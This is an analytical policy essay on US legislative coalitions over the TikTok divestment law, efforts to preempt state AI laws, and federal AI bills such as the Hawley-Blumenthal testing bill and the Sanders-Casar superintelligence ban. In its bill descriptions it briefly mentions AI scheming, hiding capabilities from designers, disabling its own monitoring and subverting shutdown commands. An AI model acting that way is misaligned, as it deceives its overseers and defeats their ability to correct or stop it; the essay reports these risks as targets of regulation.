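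This overlap might support a coalition to enact privacy legislation. Davidson and Jayapal already had a bill to stop government agencies from buying personal data that they would otherwise need a warrant to obtain. The House passed it in April 2024 by 219 votes to 199, but the Senate never took it up. A left-right alliance can evidently assemble a House majority for a privacy bill, though this one restrained only the government and did not limit companies' own collection of data.

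Distrust of TikTok's rivals and likely buyers also gave populists a reason to vote against the TikTok bill, even if they distrusted ByteDance too. Massie said that the bill could be called the "Facebook protection and enhancement act", since TikTok's largest American rival would benefit. Greene asked who would buy the app and said that she did not trust Mark Zuckerberg with its users' data. Ocasio-Cortez, who did not speak in the debate, objected publicly that the House was rushing and that the sale raised antitrust and privacy questions.

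### The Supreme Court upholds the law

TikTok and a group of its users sued, arguing that the law violated the First Amendment. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously on January 17, 2025, two days before the deadline. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech but held that its purpose, keeping China from collecting Americans' personal data, was unrelated to what anyone said on the app. They therefore applied a moderately demanding test, under which a law must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary.

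The government had also argued that China could secretly manipulate what Americans saw. The Court did not rely on that argument, and Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing separately, rejected it: "One man's 'covert content manipulation' is another's 'editorial discretion.'" The Court stressed that its holding was narrow and that a law aimed at any other speaker would need a separate analysis. The decision would therefore be only limited help in defending an AI law that restricts what a model may output. It would be more useful in defending a law about who controls a model or the data it collects.

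The U.S. Supreme Court also said that no legislator appeared to have disputed the risk from TikTok's data collection. That is mostly right. Garcia and Kamlager-Dove accepted that the concerns were genuine. Davidson came closest to denying them when he told the House that TikTok already kept its American data in Texas, in a database run by the software company Oracle.

### A year without enforcement

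Biden announced that he would not enforce the deadline because it fell on his last full day in office (Fitzhenry, 2025, *Supreme Court Rebuffs Free Speech Defense in Upholding TikTok Divestment*). TikTok shut itself down in the United States for less than a day. Donald Trump took office on January 20 and ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the law for 75 days. He had tried to ban TikTok in 2020, but by March 2024 he was saying that a ban would help Facebook.

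Four more orders extended the delay until January 2026. Trump did not use the law's own extension, which would have required him to certify progress and would have expired in April 2025. The delay lasted about four times as long as that extension allowed. Apple and Google removed TikTok from their app stores in January 2025 but restored it the next month, after Attorney General Pam Bondi assured them in writing that they would not be liable.

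The president could do this because only the attorney general can enforce the law. Under the bill's text, the attorney general "shall" investigate possible violations. But the law gave users, rival companies and states no right to sue an app store that carried TikTok, and congressional leaders did not go to court over the delay. The large majorities that passed the law in 2024 did not protect it, because the members who had voted for it would have had to confront the president again to make him apply it.

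The TikTok law was a statute upheld by the Supreme Court, but it was hardly more secure than Gail Slater's antitrust policy. A president could suspend an AI law just as easily if only the attorney general could enforce it. Congress could also let state attorneys general or injured people sue, but that works less well for a rule on testing models before release, because until a model causes harm, it may be hard to find anyone with the kind of injury that federal courts normally require.

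### The joint venture

Trump approved a plan for the sale in September 2025, and TikTok signed the agreement in December, as NewsRadio 910 WLTP's *TikTok Signs Deal To Launch New US Joint Venture* (2025) reported. The sale closed on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the Emirati investment company MGX and the private equity firm Silver Lake each took 15% of the new company, and affiliates of existing ByteDance investors hold about 30%. ByteDance kept 19.9%, according to Techdirt's *Government Lawyers Say Trump Admin Can Use TikTok Again* (2026), just below the law's 20% threshold.

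The joint venture is responsible for Americans' data and for content moderation. It licenses the recommendation algorithm from ByteDance and retrains it on American data. ByteDance keeps the American advertising and shopping businesses. Those arrangements are hard to reconcile with a ban on "any operational relationship", but the law leaves that judgment to the president. The bill allowed 90 days to challenge a presidential determination in court. Counted from Trump's approval of the plan, that period ended in December 2025, before the sale closed.

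In July 2026 the Justice Department concluded that TikTok now "functions independently of ByteDance" and that the 2022 ban on government devices no longer covered it, according to MediaPost's *Federal Employees Can Download TikTok On Government Devices* (2026). The White House lifted the ban the next month. Congress kept its own ban for staff, *TikTok Unbanned On Government Phones Despite Security Concerns* (2026) reported. A House committee also arranged for the joint venture's chief security officer to testify in September and answer members' questions about continuing Chinese involvement, according to Rozen's *TikTok US chief security officer to testify before US House* (2026).

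The sale reduced ByteDance's ownership and probably its access to data, although Oracle was already storing the data in 2024. The sale also bore out several of the opponents' warnings. Kamlager-Dove had predicted that a future president would use the law "to profit and silence". There is little public evidence that the law has been used to silence anyone, but Trump decided when it applied and whether the sale satisfied it, and Oracle's co-founder, Larry Ellison, is one of his allies.

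### China, or a company with few friends

The must-pass bill explains less of the TikTok law's passage than it seems to, though one could conclude that it and the involvement of a foreign adversary achieved what populist anger at technology companies had not. House leaders attached the TikTok text after 352 members had voted for it, so its place in the package was partly a result of its support. The package mattered mainly in the Senate, where it spared the text a slow committee process and a separate fight for floor time.

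A competing explanation is that TikTok was an easy target because it was a single foreign company with few allies in Congress. Three other proposals from the same period help test this.

| Measure | Aimed at a foreign adversary? | Who would bear the burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| TikTok law (2024) | Yes | One Chinese-owned company | Enacted |
| Ban on selling sensitive data to adversaries (2024) | Yes | American data brokers, on a small part of their sales | Enacted in the same package |
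| RESTRICT Act (2023) | Yes | Any technology company with ties to an adversary, at the executive's discretion | No floor vote |
| American Privacy Rights Act (2024) | No | Most large companies that hold personal data | No floor vote |

The data-broker law shows that Congress could pass a restriction without singling out one foreign target. It restricts an American industry, and the House passed it by 414 votes to 0. But it bars sales only to a few countries and companies under their control, so it cost the industry little. The American Privacy Rights Act, which came from the same House committee that spring, would have restricted what companies did with data at home, and it failed. The RESTRICT Act shows that targeting foreign adversaries was not enough to get a bill passed. It would have let the Commerce Department block a wide range of foreign technology, and opponents on the left and right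 attacked it as a grant of unchecked power. Even the TikTok bill's sponsors distanced themselves from it.

The four bills suggest that the two explanations work together, though four are too few to settle the matter. Fear of China gave members of both parties the same reason to act, and few American companies resisted because they had little to lose. TikTok had the support of its users, wealthy American investors in ByteDance and, by the time of the House vote, Trump. They could not defeat the bill, but Trump could suspend it once he was president.

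American developers of frontier AI are in a much stronger position than ByteDance was. They employ people and build data centers in many congressional districts, and they can use the argument about China against regulation by saying it would let Chinese laboratories overtake them. The TikTok case is therefore better evidence of support for measures directed at China, such as the limits on chip exports that members want in the annual defense bill, than for mandatory testing of American models. The safety-relevant rule closest to the TikTok law would require developers to protect their models from theft by foreign governments. It would bind American companies, but supporters could defend it with the same argument that won the TikTok bill 352 votes in the House.

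## The fights over blocking state AI laws

In 2024, left-wing populists and a few on the right opposed the TikTok bill in the House and lost. A year later, populists in both parties were on the winning side when the Senate removed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws from the budget reconciliation bill. Since then, Republican leaders have tried to put preemption of state AI laws into the annual defense bill, President Trump has pursued it by executive order, and a bipartisan group of House members has offered federal safety rules in exchange for it. These disputes are the clearest test so far of whether left and right populists can together block AI legislation.

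### The ban in the House budget bill

The proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation began as a section of a budget text that Brett Guthrie, the chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, released on May 11, 2025. Three days later the committee rejected an amendment to remove it, according to Hendrix's *US House Committee Advances 10-Year Moratorium on State AI Regulation* (2025). Guthrie wanted to end what he saw as a patchwork of state rules. Legislators in 45 states had considered nearly 600 AI bills that year, according to The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states’ AI regulations* (2025).

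The version that reached the House floor barred states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI systems in interstate commerce, except laws with criminal penalties. It included no federal rules to replace the state laws. The House passed the whole budget bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214, according to IAPP's *Proposed moratorium on state-level AI regulation heads to US Senate*.

That vote is poor evidence of support for the moratorium, because the bill also dealt with taxes, Medicaid and the border. Marjorie Taylor Greene voted for it and later said she had not known about the AI section and would otherwise have voted no. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, although party leaders might have found another vote or dropped the section to keep hers. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill can evidently get it through a chamber before some members who would oppose it have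 noticed it.

Reconciliation bills can deal only with spending and taxes. The Senate text, which Ted Cruz championed as chair of the Commerce Committee, therefore made the moratorium a condition of federal broadband grants, as Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, explained in *Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws*. A later version applied only to states that wanted part of a new $500 million fund, but Cantwell objected that this still put the whole $42 billion broadband program at risk.

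The White House and the leaders of both chambers initially supported the ban. Microsoft and Meta considered it a top priority, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate Votes 99-1 to Strip AI Provision From Trump's Tax Bill* (2025). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told Cruz at a May hearing that it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of rules. Supporters also argued that state regulation would help China catch up.

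Opposition grew mostly after the House vote. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes an alliance of Bernie Sanders, the Massachusetts Democrat Ed Markey, union leaders, religious conservatives, Steve Bannon and Greene. Josh Hawley was among the first senators to demand the ban's removal. The Dispatch reported that 17 Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, wrote to the leaders of both chambers. Forty state attorneys general also objected.

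Much of this opposition was organized. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, helped assemble more than 130 advocacy groups and 260 state legislators. On the right, Mike Davis returned to Bannon's program, where he had promoted the antitrust package in 2022, to attack an "AI amnesty" and urge viewers to call their senators. He also texted Trump to ask him to stay neutral, according to the Associated Press' *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*.

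### The Blackburn-Cruz compromise

Marsha Blackburn had vowed to remove the moratorium, partly because Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects musicians from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz announced a compromise, the text of which appears in the Congressional Record (2025).

1. A state that accepted any of the new $500 million could not enforce its laws regulating AI for five years.
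2. The state could still enforce laws that made AI easier to deploy.
3. It could also enforce general laws on subjects such as deceptive business practices, children's online safety and the use of a person's name, voice or likeness.
4. Those general laws could not place an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems.
5. If the state broke these conditions, the federal government could take back its broadband grants, apparently including grants from the older $42 billion program.

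The fourth condition weakened the third. If a state used a child-safety law to make a chatbot company check its users' ages, the company could argue that the cost was disproportionate, and the state might have to win that argument in court to protect its grants. The Consumer Federation of America's *New AI Moratorium Deal Makes Provision More Dangerous for Consumers* (2025) called the compromise worse than the original. That seems overstated, since the original would have lasted twice as long, but Blackburn had won less protection for children and artists than the list of exceptions suggested.

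A state law on frontier AI would have had no protection. A law requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans, for example, applies specifically to AI, so it would not count as a general law.

According to Woolf, Bannon and others contacted Blackburn's office in outrage. On the evening of June 30, she abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in an amendment to strike the whole section. Markey and Susan Collins, a Maine Republican, also backed it, according to Route Fifty's *Senate overwhelmingly passes amendment removing state AI moratorium* (2025). Hendrix's *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (2025) quotes Blackburn's statement that the language could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". It is hard to separate the effect of this pressure from that of her own doubts about the text.

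She did not reject preemption in principle, but she said Congress should not block state laws until it had passed the Kids Online Safety Act and a privacy law that would themselves override state rules. Her later package with the White House was consistent with that position.

### Why 99–1 overstates the agreement

The Senate voted after 4 a.m. on July 1. Cruz first withdrew the compromise, which he said "would have passed easily" if Blackburn had kept to it. He told the Senate that many of his colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter and suggested adopting her amendment by voice vote, which records no names. Blackburn asked for a roll call. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the provision, with Cruz in the majority. Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who opposed the wider budget bill, cast the only vote against the amendment.

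By then the moratorium's supporters had lost, so they had nothing to gain from voting for it, and opponents could use a recorded vote to protect AI companies from state law in campaign advertisements. The roll call therefore shows that senators did not want to defend a doomed moratorium in public. That is some evidence that it was unpopular, but it does not show that 99 senators wanted states to regulate AI.

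Earlier statements give a better idea of the balance. The 47 members of the Democratic caucus needed four Republicans to remove the section, because a tie would have left it in the bill. That same night an attempt to remove a school-voucher program failed by 50 to 50. At least six Republicans had expressed doubts about the AI moratorium or opposed it:

- Blackburn and Hawley had both promised to strip it out.
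- Rick Scott of Florida wanted states to keep their freedom to innovate, and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin thought ten years "might be a little long", according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Titans Flex Clout to Leverage Tax Bill to Override State Laws*.
- Woolf lists Rand Paul among the Republicans who rebelled.
- Collins had joined the effort to strike the section.

If the other 47 Republicans had supported the moratorium, it would have lost by 53 to 47. The compromise briefly won Blackburn back, and its shorter term might have satisfied Johnson. Winning both would have left 51 votes for removal, so one more Republican switching sides could have saved the moratorium.

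This is only a count of public statements, and participants disagreed about how many votes the moratorium really had. Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for safeguards, told Woolf that everyone had realized it lacked the votes. *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* (Brown and O'Brien, 2025) reports that Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that opposed the moratorium, thought it might have survived only hours earlier. The Senate was probably closer to evenly divided than to unanimous.

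### Six objections to one provision

The opponents agreed that the moratorium should go, but they had different reasons and would have accepted different concessions.

| Objection | Who raised it | What might have met it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of state authority | Greene and the Republican governors | Leaving the states' powers alone |
| Harm to children | Blackburn and bereaved parents | Strong federal child-safety rules, or a secure exemption for state ones |
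| Imitation of artists | Blackburn | An exemption for laws like Tennessee's |
| Power of technology companies | Markey, Davis and Bannon | Federal limits on the companies |
| Loss of jobs | Bannon | Protection for workers |
| Dangerous future systems | Greene, Bannon and AI safety groups | Federal testing or other controls on frontier AI |

Many opponents of the moratorium had more than one motive. Greene called it a violation of states' rights and warned that nobody knew what AI would be able to do in ten years. Bannon talked about job losses and compared the coming change to the Big Bang. Salon's *Summoning the demon* (2025) reports that he called the heads of leading AI companies "four horsemen of the apocalypse". Joe Allen, who works on Bannon's program, told Woolf that he considers it blasphemous to try to build something greater than the human mind.

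Distrust of large technology companies came closest to a common motive. Seattle Medium's *Senate removes AI regulation moratorium* quoted Markey as saying after the vote that Congress would not sell out children to enrich "Big Tech billionaires". Huckabee Sanders wrote, "This is how you take on big tech!" Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, told the Associated Press that hostility to these companies had been the deciding factor among Republicans.

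Populists on the left and right rejected the moratorium for the same reason, distrust of the companies, as the spatial model predicts. The model does not account for the governors and state attorneys general, who had an interest in keeping their powers whether or not they distrusted the companies.

Some opponents were sincerely concerned about catastrophic risk, but that concern probably did not decide the outcome. Blackburn cited concerns about children, artists and conservatives. Megan Garcia, whose son died after using a chatbot, wrote to lawmakers that the moratorium would let companies market dangerous products "with impunity". Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, said she wanted to protect children but also to keep Texas "a light touch regulation state". A coalition that included Paxton could block a ban on state laws much more easily than it could agree on what those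 laws should require.

### The defense bill

In November 2025, House Republicans, including Majority Leader Steve Scalise, revived preemption and looked for a way to attach it to the annual defense bill (Quinlan, 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws*). Trump publicly called for a single federal standard. David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen promoted the effort. Andreessen called a patchwork of state rules "a startup killer".

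The same kinds of opponents objected, this time before either chamber voted. Bannon attacked the plan on his program, and Elizabeth Warren opposed it from the left. Florida Governor Ron DeSantis called putting it in the defense bill "an insult to voters", according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*. In early December Scalise conceded that the defense bill was not the right place for the plan, and negotiators left it out of the final text.

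In July, the moratorium's opponents had needed Republican dissenters in the Senate. The defense bill, unlike the budget bill, needed 60 votes, so at least seven Democrats would have had to accept preemption, and Democrats could have blocked it without Hawley or Paul. Populists on the right still mattered because their criticism made the plan politically harder for Republican leaders to pursue, but without a roll call nobody can say how many Republican votes they influenced.

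### The executive order of December 2025

On December 11, 2025, Trump signed an executive order that also sought to block state AI laws, but without Congress. Techdirt's *Trump Pretends To Block State AI Laws; Media Pretends That’s Legal* (2025) pointed out that a president cannot block state laws by executive order, though many headlines reported that Trump had done so. An executive order directs federal agencies. A state law remains in force unless Congress overrides it, an agency does so with authority from Congress, or a court strikes it down.

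The order therefore used several indirect methods. It directed the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the laws it considered too burdensome. States with laws on that list could lose some broadband money. The order also asked the Federal Communications Commission and the FTC to consider using their existing powers to override state rules. California was the most exposed because it had passed more AI laws since 2016 than any other state, according to The Markup's *State AI regulation is in the crosshairs of Trump executive order* (2025).

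Finally, the order directed White House advisers to draft a preemption law for Congress that would spare state laws on child safety, data-center infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. The child-safety exception addressed one of the objections that had defeated the moratorium. The order listed no exception for laws on catastrophic risk.

Trump's order has had little effect on state legislatures so far. States introduced more AI bills in 2026 than in 2025, according to Future of Privacy Forum figures reported in June (The News International, *States press ahead with AI laws despite Trump's warning*, 2026). New York's governor signed a frontier AI law about a week after the order. But the number of bills is an incomplete measure, because a legislature threatened with a lawsuit can weaken a bill instead of dropping it.

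In May 2026 the prevailing view in the White House was still that the government should knock down most state AI laws, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reported in November that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil-liberties group, had contested every federal preemption effort since the order. That month the Justice Department also formed a task force on AI, but its job is to coordinate the department's own criminal and civil enforcement, according to Dille (2026) in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*.

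### Federal rules in exchange for preemption

After the 2025 vote, ARI said that freezing state laws "without a serious replacement" could not succeed politically. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, joined two more members from each party to offer a replacement, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act.

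The draft would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years. States could still regulate how people and companies used the models. Trahan's office said in a document that the draft would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois and let state attorneys general enforce the federal standards instead. The draft would also have overridden a California law that requires developers to summarize their training data.

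In return, the draft set safety-relevant rules for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes the main ones:

- Each developer would publish a plan for judging whether its models posed a catastrophic risk, which the draft defined as a foreseeable and material risk of killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in property damage.
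- The plan would cover the protection of the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, and the response to serious safety incidents.
- It would also cover models that the company used only internally, including the risk that a model would evade human oversight.
- Violations could cost up to $1 million a day.

The maximum penalty is $365 million a year, which is a serious sum for a developer near the revenue threshold but affordable for the largest companies. The rules on internal use are more significant, because a law that applies only when a company releases a model would not cover the dangers of using it internally.

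The opposition again crossed party lines. ARI, the AFL-CIO union federation and the American Civil Liberties Union objected to the preemption. Brad Carson, ARI's president and a former Democratic congressman, said the draft would turn the existing minimum standards into a maximum. If Congress had enacted it at the end of 2026, no state could have enforced a stricter rule on model development before the end of 2029, however capable models had become.

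Brendan Steinhauser, a conservative campaigner who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, praised the draft's attention to catastrophic risk but opposed preemption. He argued that a national standard should protect people at least as well as the state laws it overrides. That test is reasonable but hard to apply to this draft, which would have strengthened some rules on frontier developers while preventing states from adding others. The line between developing and deploying a model is also unclear. A duty to test a model before release could count as a rule on either, so companies would have had good reason to challenge it in court.

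The sponsors' draft was a compromise between the parties, but it did not win over the leaders or organizations on either side. A House Democratic commission on AI, led by Ted Lieu, Valerie Foushee and Josh Gottheimer, said the draft did "not meet the enormity of the moment". Scalise supported preemption but wanted Guthrie's committee to write the bill, according to Roll Call's *Rush to regulate AI divides Democrats in Congress* (2026). Some industry groups also opposed the draft, as the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* reported.

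In July Obernolte introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among its five original cosponsors. *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) describes it as a stand-alone measure on audits and transparency for frontier developers. The bill left out much of the draft's other material but did not settle the dispute over preemption. The sponsors' summary still presents uniform national standards as a way to avoid a patchwork of state regulation, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Preemption was also an issue in that autumn's talks between Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

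### What the coalition preserved

When the Senate voted in July 2025, no state had a frontier AI law in force. California enacted one that September and New York followed in December. By June 2026 Trahan's office counted Illinois as a third state with such a law. The House version of the moratorium would have made these laws unenforceable until 2035. Under the Senate compromise, a state could have kept its law by refusing the new money. California might well have done so, but smaller states would have found the money harder to give up.

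The coalition's victory therefore probably made frontier AI somewhat safer, because it left the states free to regulate when Congress was offering nothing in exchange. How much safer depends on how much the state laws change what developers do. Most members of the coalition had not asked for those laws. Hawley, DeSantis, Markey and the country music industry could all oppose the moratorium without taking a position on whether a company should test a model for its ability to help build a weapon.

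This makes the protection fragile. A future bill could override state rules on frontier models while exempting state laws on children and artists more securely than the 2025 compromise did. Such a bill might win over Blackburn and some of the family groups without giving anything to people who worry about catastrophic risk. The executive order's child-safety exception and Blackburn's package with the White House both point in that direction.

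Blocking preemption can also hurt safety. Scalise and other Republican leaders want preemption in any federal AI law, so refusing it may mean going without national audits and incident reporting. Safety groups did not face this choice in 2025, because the moratorium came with no federal rules. The Obernolte-Trahan draft included such rules, but both ARI and the Alliance for Secure AI decided the rules were not worth three years of preemption.

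## What the AI bills would do

Populists of both parties only had to vote against the moratorium on state AI laws to defeat it. They have had to specify in their own bills what they want instead, including who must test a model, who may sue, which department decides and what the penalties are.

The comparison below covers eight bills from the Congress of 2025–2026. Bernie Sanders or Josh Hawley is a lead sponsor of seven, and the eighth comes from two House members outside the populist wings. The bills are well known and were chosen to cover all three classes of rule, so they cannot show what share of populist bills concern safety. Steptoe (2026), a law firm, tracks many other federal AI bills, including ones on robocalls and faked likenesses.

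The selection leaves out at least two distributional bills with populist sponsors. In July 2025, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed a bill against companies that train models on pirated works (Office of Sen. Josh Hawley, *Hawley, Blumenthal Unveil Bipartisan Bill Empowering Working Americans to Sue Big Tech*, 2025). In June 2026, Sanders introduced the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would finance the fund with a one-time tax on the stock of the largest AI companies. The selection also leaves out the GUARD Act on children's chatbots, the Obernolte-Trahan proposals, and the bills by Mark Warner and by Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar.

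### A federal test that no model has to pass

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on September 29, 2025. It would create a testing program at the Department of Energy, which already oversees the national nuclear weapons laboratories. The program would cover any system whose training took more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations (U.S. Senate, 2025).

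1. A developer comes under the law once it takes steps to start a training run of that size for a commercial system.
2. It must join the program and hand over whatever the department requests, which may include the code, the training data and the model's weights.
3. The department tests the system for "adverse AI incidents". Its testers must include red teams, specialists who attack a system the way a skilled criminal or a hostile state would.
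4. The department gives the developer a formal report on the risks it found and recommends ways to contain them.
5. The developer may then release the system, provided it has taken part and supplied what the department asked for.

The bill would make compulsory the kind of testing that Trump's 2026 order left voluntary, without giving anyone the power to stop a release because of the results. If the testers found that a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, the department would have to tell the developer, but a developer that had cooperated fully could release the model the next day.

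A company that refused to cooperate, or released a model without cooperating, would pay at least $1 million for each day of the violation. The bill sets no maximum, so a court could presumably impose much more on a company that could easily afford the minimum. The Obernolte-Trahan draft capped a developer's penalty at $1 million a day.

The bill also defines "deploy" as giving people outside the company access to the system. A developer that kept a model for its own researchers would have to submit it for testing if the department asked, but the ban on deployment would not apply. The Obernolte-Trahan draft would cover such internal use.

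The program would be valuable mainly for what Congress learned from it. Within 360 days the energy secretary would have to recommend a permanent system of oversight, with options such as licensing and automatic monitoring of AI hardware, and then update the plan every year. Although the bill's sponsor is a conservative Republican, it would also require the program to propose ways to prevent or manage superintelligence if it "seems likely to arise", including "potential nationalization". The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

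Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025) noted that the bill provides no new money and gives the department no power to regulate developers. It still called the bill a de facto regulatory scheme, because companies must supply information or pay a penalty, and predicted that it would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction is too confident, since only Congress could make the test results binding. But the bill plainly prepares for that step, and its sponsors would probably agree.

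The lack of money is a more practical weakness, because good red teams are expensive and an underfunded program could satisfy the law with shallow tests. The department might also end up with copies of every leading model's weights, which would make it an obvious target for foreign spies. The bill provides for classified testing but sets no specific rules for protecting the weights.

The fixed threshold would also become outdated. Developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing power, so a dangerous model could eventually fall below 10²⁶ operations. The secretary could propose a new definition, but it would take effect only after Congress enacted a resolution approving it.

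### Lost jobs as an "adverse AI incident"

The definition of "adverse AI incident" combines two classes of harm. Most of the list concerns safety:

- loss of control of an AI system
- the risk that a foreign adversary or terrorist group turns a system into a weapon
- threats to critical infrastructure, such as the power grid
- "scheming behavior", in which a system deceives its designers or operators, for example by hiding what it can do

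The definition also includes "a significant erosion of civil liberties, economic competition, and healthy labor markets". This is the language of a distributional or civil-rights rule, and it fits Hawley's complaints about the industry. It may help him defend the bill to voters who care more about jobs than about AI escaping human control.

The definition of an adverse incident has little direct effect on companies, because the bill does not require them to report such incidents or punish them for causing one. The definition mainly determines what the department tests for, and it includes harm that laboratory tests cannot measure. Testers can check whether a model in a simulated office tries to disable its own monitoring, but whether it will erode the labor market depends on how many employers buy it and what they do with it. A small program could spend a lot of its time on forecasts that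 economists elsewhere are better placed to make.

The definition of a loss-of-control scenario is also very broad. It includes a system that "behaves contrary to its instruction", so a chatbot that answered in French after a user asked for English would qualify. This breadth causes few problems in a research program, because the department can decide which failures to study, but Congress would have to narrow the definition before using it to impose duties, and especially before penalizing each incident.

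The bill is therefore mainly a safety-relevant rule. It went to Cruz's Commerce Committee. Nearly a year later, its sponsors were pressing congressional leaders for a vote (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

### A ban, a pause and a new department

Sanders and Greg Casar want the government to be able to stop a model. Sanders announced their bill on September 3, 2026, the day OpenAI released its Astra model, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). He argued that companies that admit they are losing control of a technology should not be free to make it more powerful. The two introduced the bill as the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on September 23.

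Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, describes two definitions of the superintelligence that the Sanders bill would permanently ban. One covers a system that outperforms people in most domains or tasks, and the other covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. A system only has to meet one definition to be banned, so one that outperformed people at most tasks would be illegal even if it reliably followed their instructions.

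For less powerful systems, the bill proposes a pause and then permanent controls. The pause would begin at once and cover systems trained with at least 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the threshold in the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. It would last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit a plan before developing a system and get final approval before releasing it to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026).

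The department would monitor frontier systems at every stage, including development. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, an early September summary by Sanders and Casar, adds that the department would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. Individuals who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which usually means losing the right to operate.

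| | Hawley-Blumenthal testing bill | Sanders-Casar bill |
|---|---|---|
| Systems covered | More than 10²⁶ training operations | At least 10²⁵ for the pause; other tests for the bans |
| Who is in charge | An existing department | A new cabinet department |
| Condition for release | Taking part in testing | Government approval |
| Internal use | Testing on request | Banned for systems with listed dangerous traits |
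| Superintelligence | The department studies it and proposes options | Permanent ban |
| Main penalty | At least $1 million a day | Up to 20 years in prison; loss of the right to operate |
| Duration | Seven years | Ban permanent; pause ends when rules are in place |

The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would stay in force even if a president never staffed the department. The TikTok law was weaker in this respect because a president who disliked it could keep the app available by doing nothing. Under the Sanders-Casar bill, a president could still tell prosecutors to ignore violations, but companies would be relying on his promise, and their executives could face prison under a later president.

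A ban in one country does not stop development in others. Casar acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. The bill would direct the new department to work with the State Department to seek such agreements, and the sponsors' summary also mentions export controls. Casar responded to the companies that letting them set limits according to their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". That is a good argument for regulating them, but it doesn't address what happens if Chinese developers carry on. A pause would gain time only as long as American developers stayed well ahead or their rivals slowed down too.

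Several employees of leading AI companies, including a safety researcher at OpenAI, endorsed the bill. No Republican appears to have sponsored it. Fortune's "It doesn't take a genius to say, 'slow it down'" (2026) and Roll Call both describe it as a proposal by two progressives, and neither names a Republican supporter in Congress.

### Whether the ban covers today's models

The best-known objection to the Sanders-Casar bill is that it would outlaw systems already in use. Del Schlangen argued this in Reason, a libertarian magazine, in November 2026. The argument rests more on the bill's second prohibition, which covers any system with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", than on its definition of superintelligence.

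The bill defines such a characteristic as anything that "could lead to" superintelligence and lists six examples, including a system's ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people, to hack into computers and to modify its own functions. It bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying a system that has even one of the listed characteristics, and the ban covers use inside a company.

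The first trait on the list is the capacity "to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Schlangen points to the sponsors' press release, which describes today's models as able to automate research, build smarter AI, get around restrictions and hack into computers. He also cites METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in an earlier period, mostly because the company used AI in its research. A model that automates AI research is covered regardless of how much it speeds up the work, though it is debatable whether doubling the pace counts as "greatly" accelerating it.

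Reason also objects that the criminal penalties apply to reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. An executive who knew that a model might have one of the six traits and kept it without checking could be guilty of a crime, even if the model never harmed anyone.

Schlangen seems to be right about the text. The sponsors in effect hold that the systems are already dangerous and that the law should cover them. They want the new department to supervise the removal of capabilities such as subverting shutdown commands, which suggests that they expect companies to alter existing models before using them again. Casar also stressed that the bill would not pause all AI, and praised AI's potential for "medical breakthroughs". A program that only reads X-rays would very likely remain legal.

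A general-purpose model is harder to keep legal in this way. It uses largely the same skill to write code for an AI experiment as to write code for a bank, so a company that removed the first ability might lose much of the second. The sponsors may consider that loss acceptable. If so, they should defend the bill as a ban on many of the most capable models now on sale, which is a much bigger measure than a ban on a future superintelligence.

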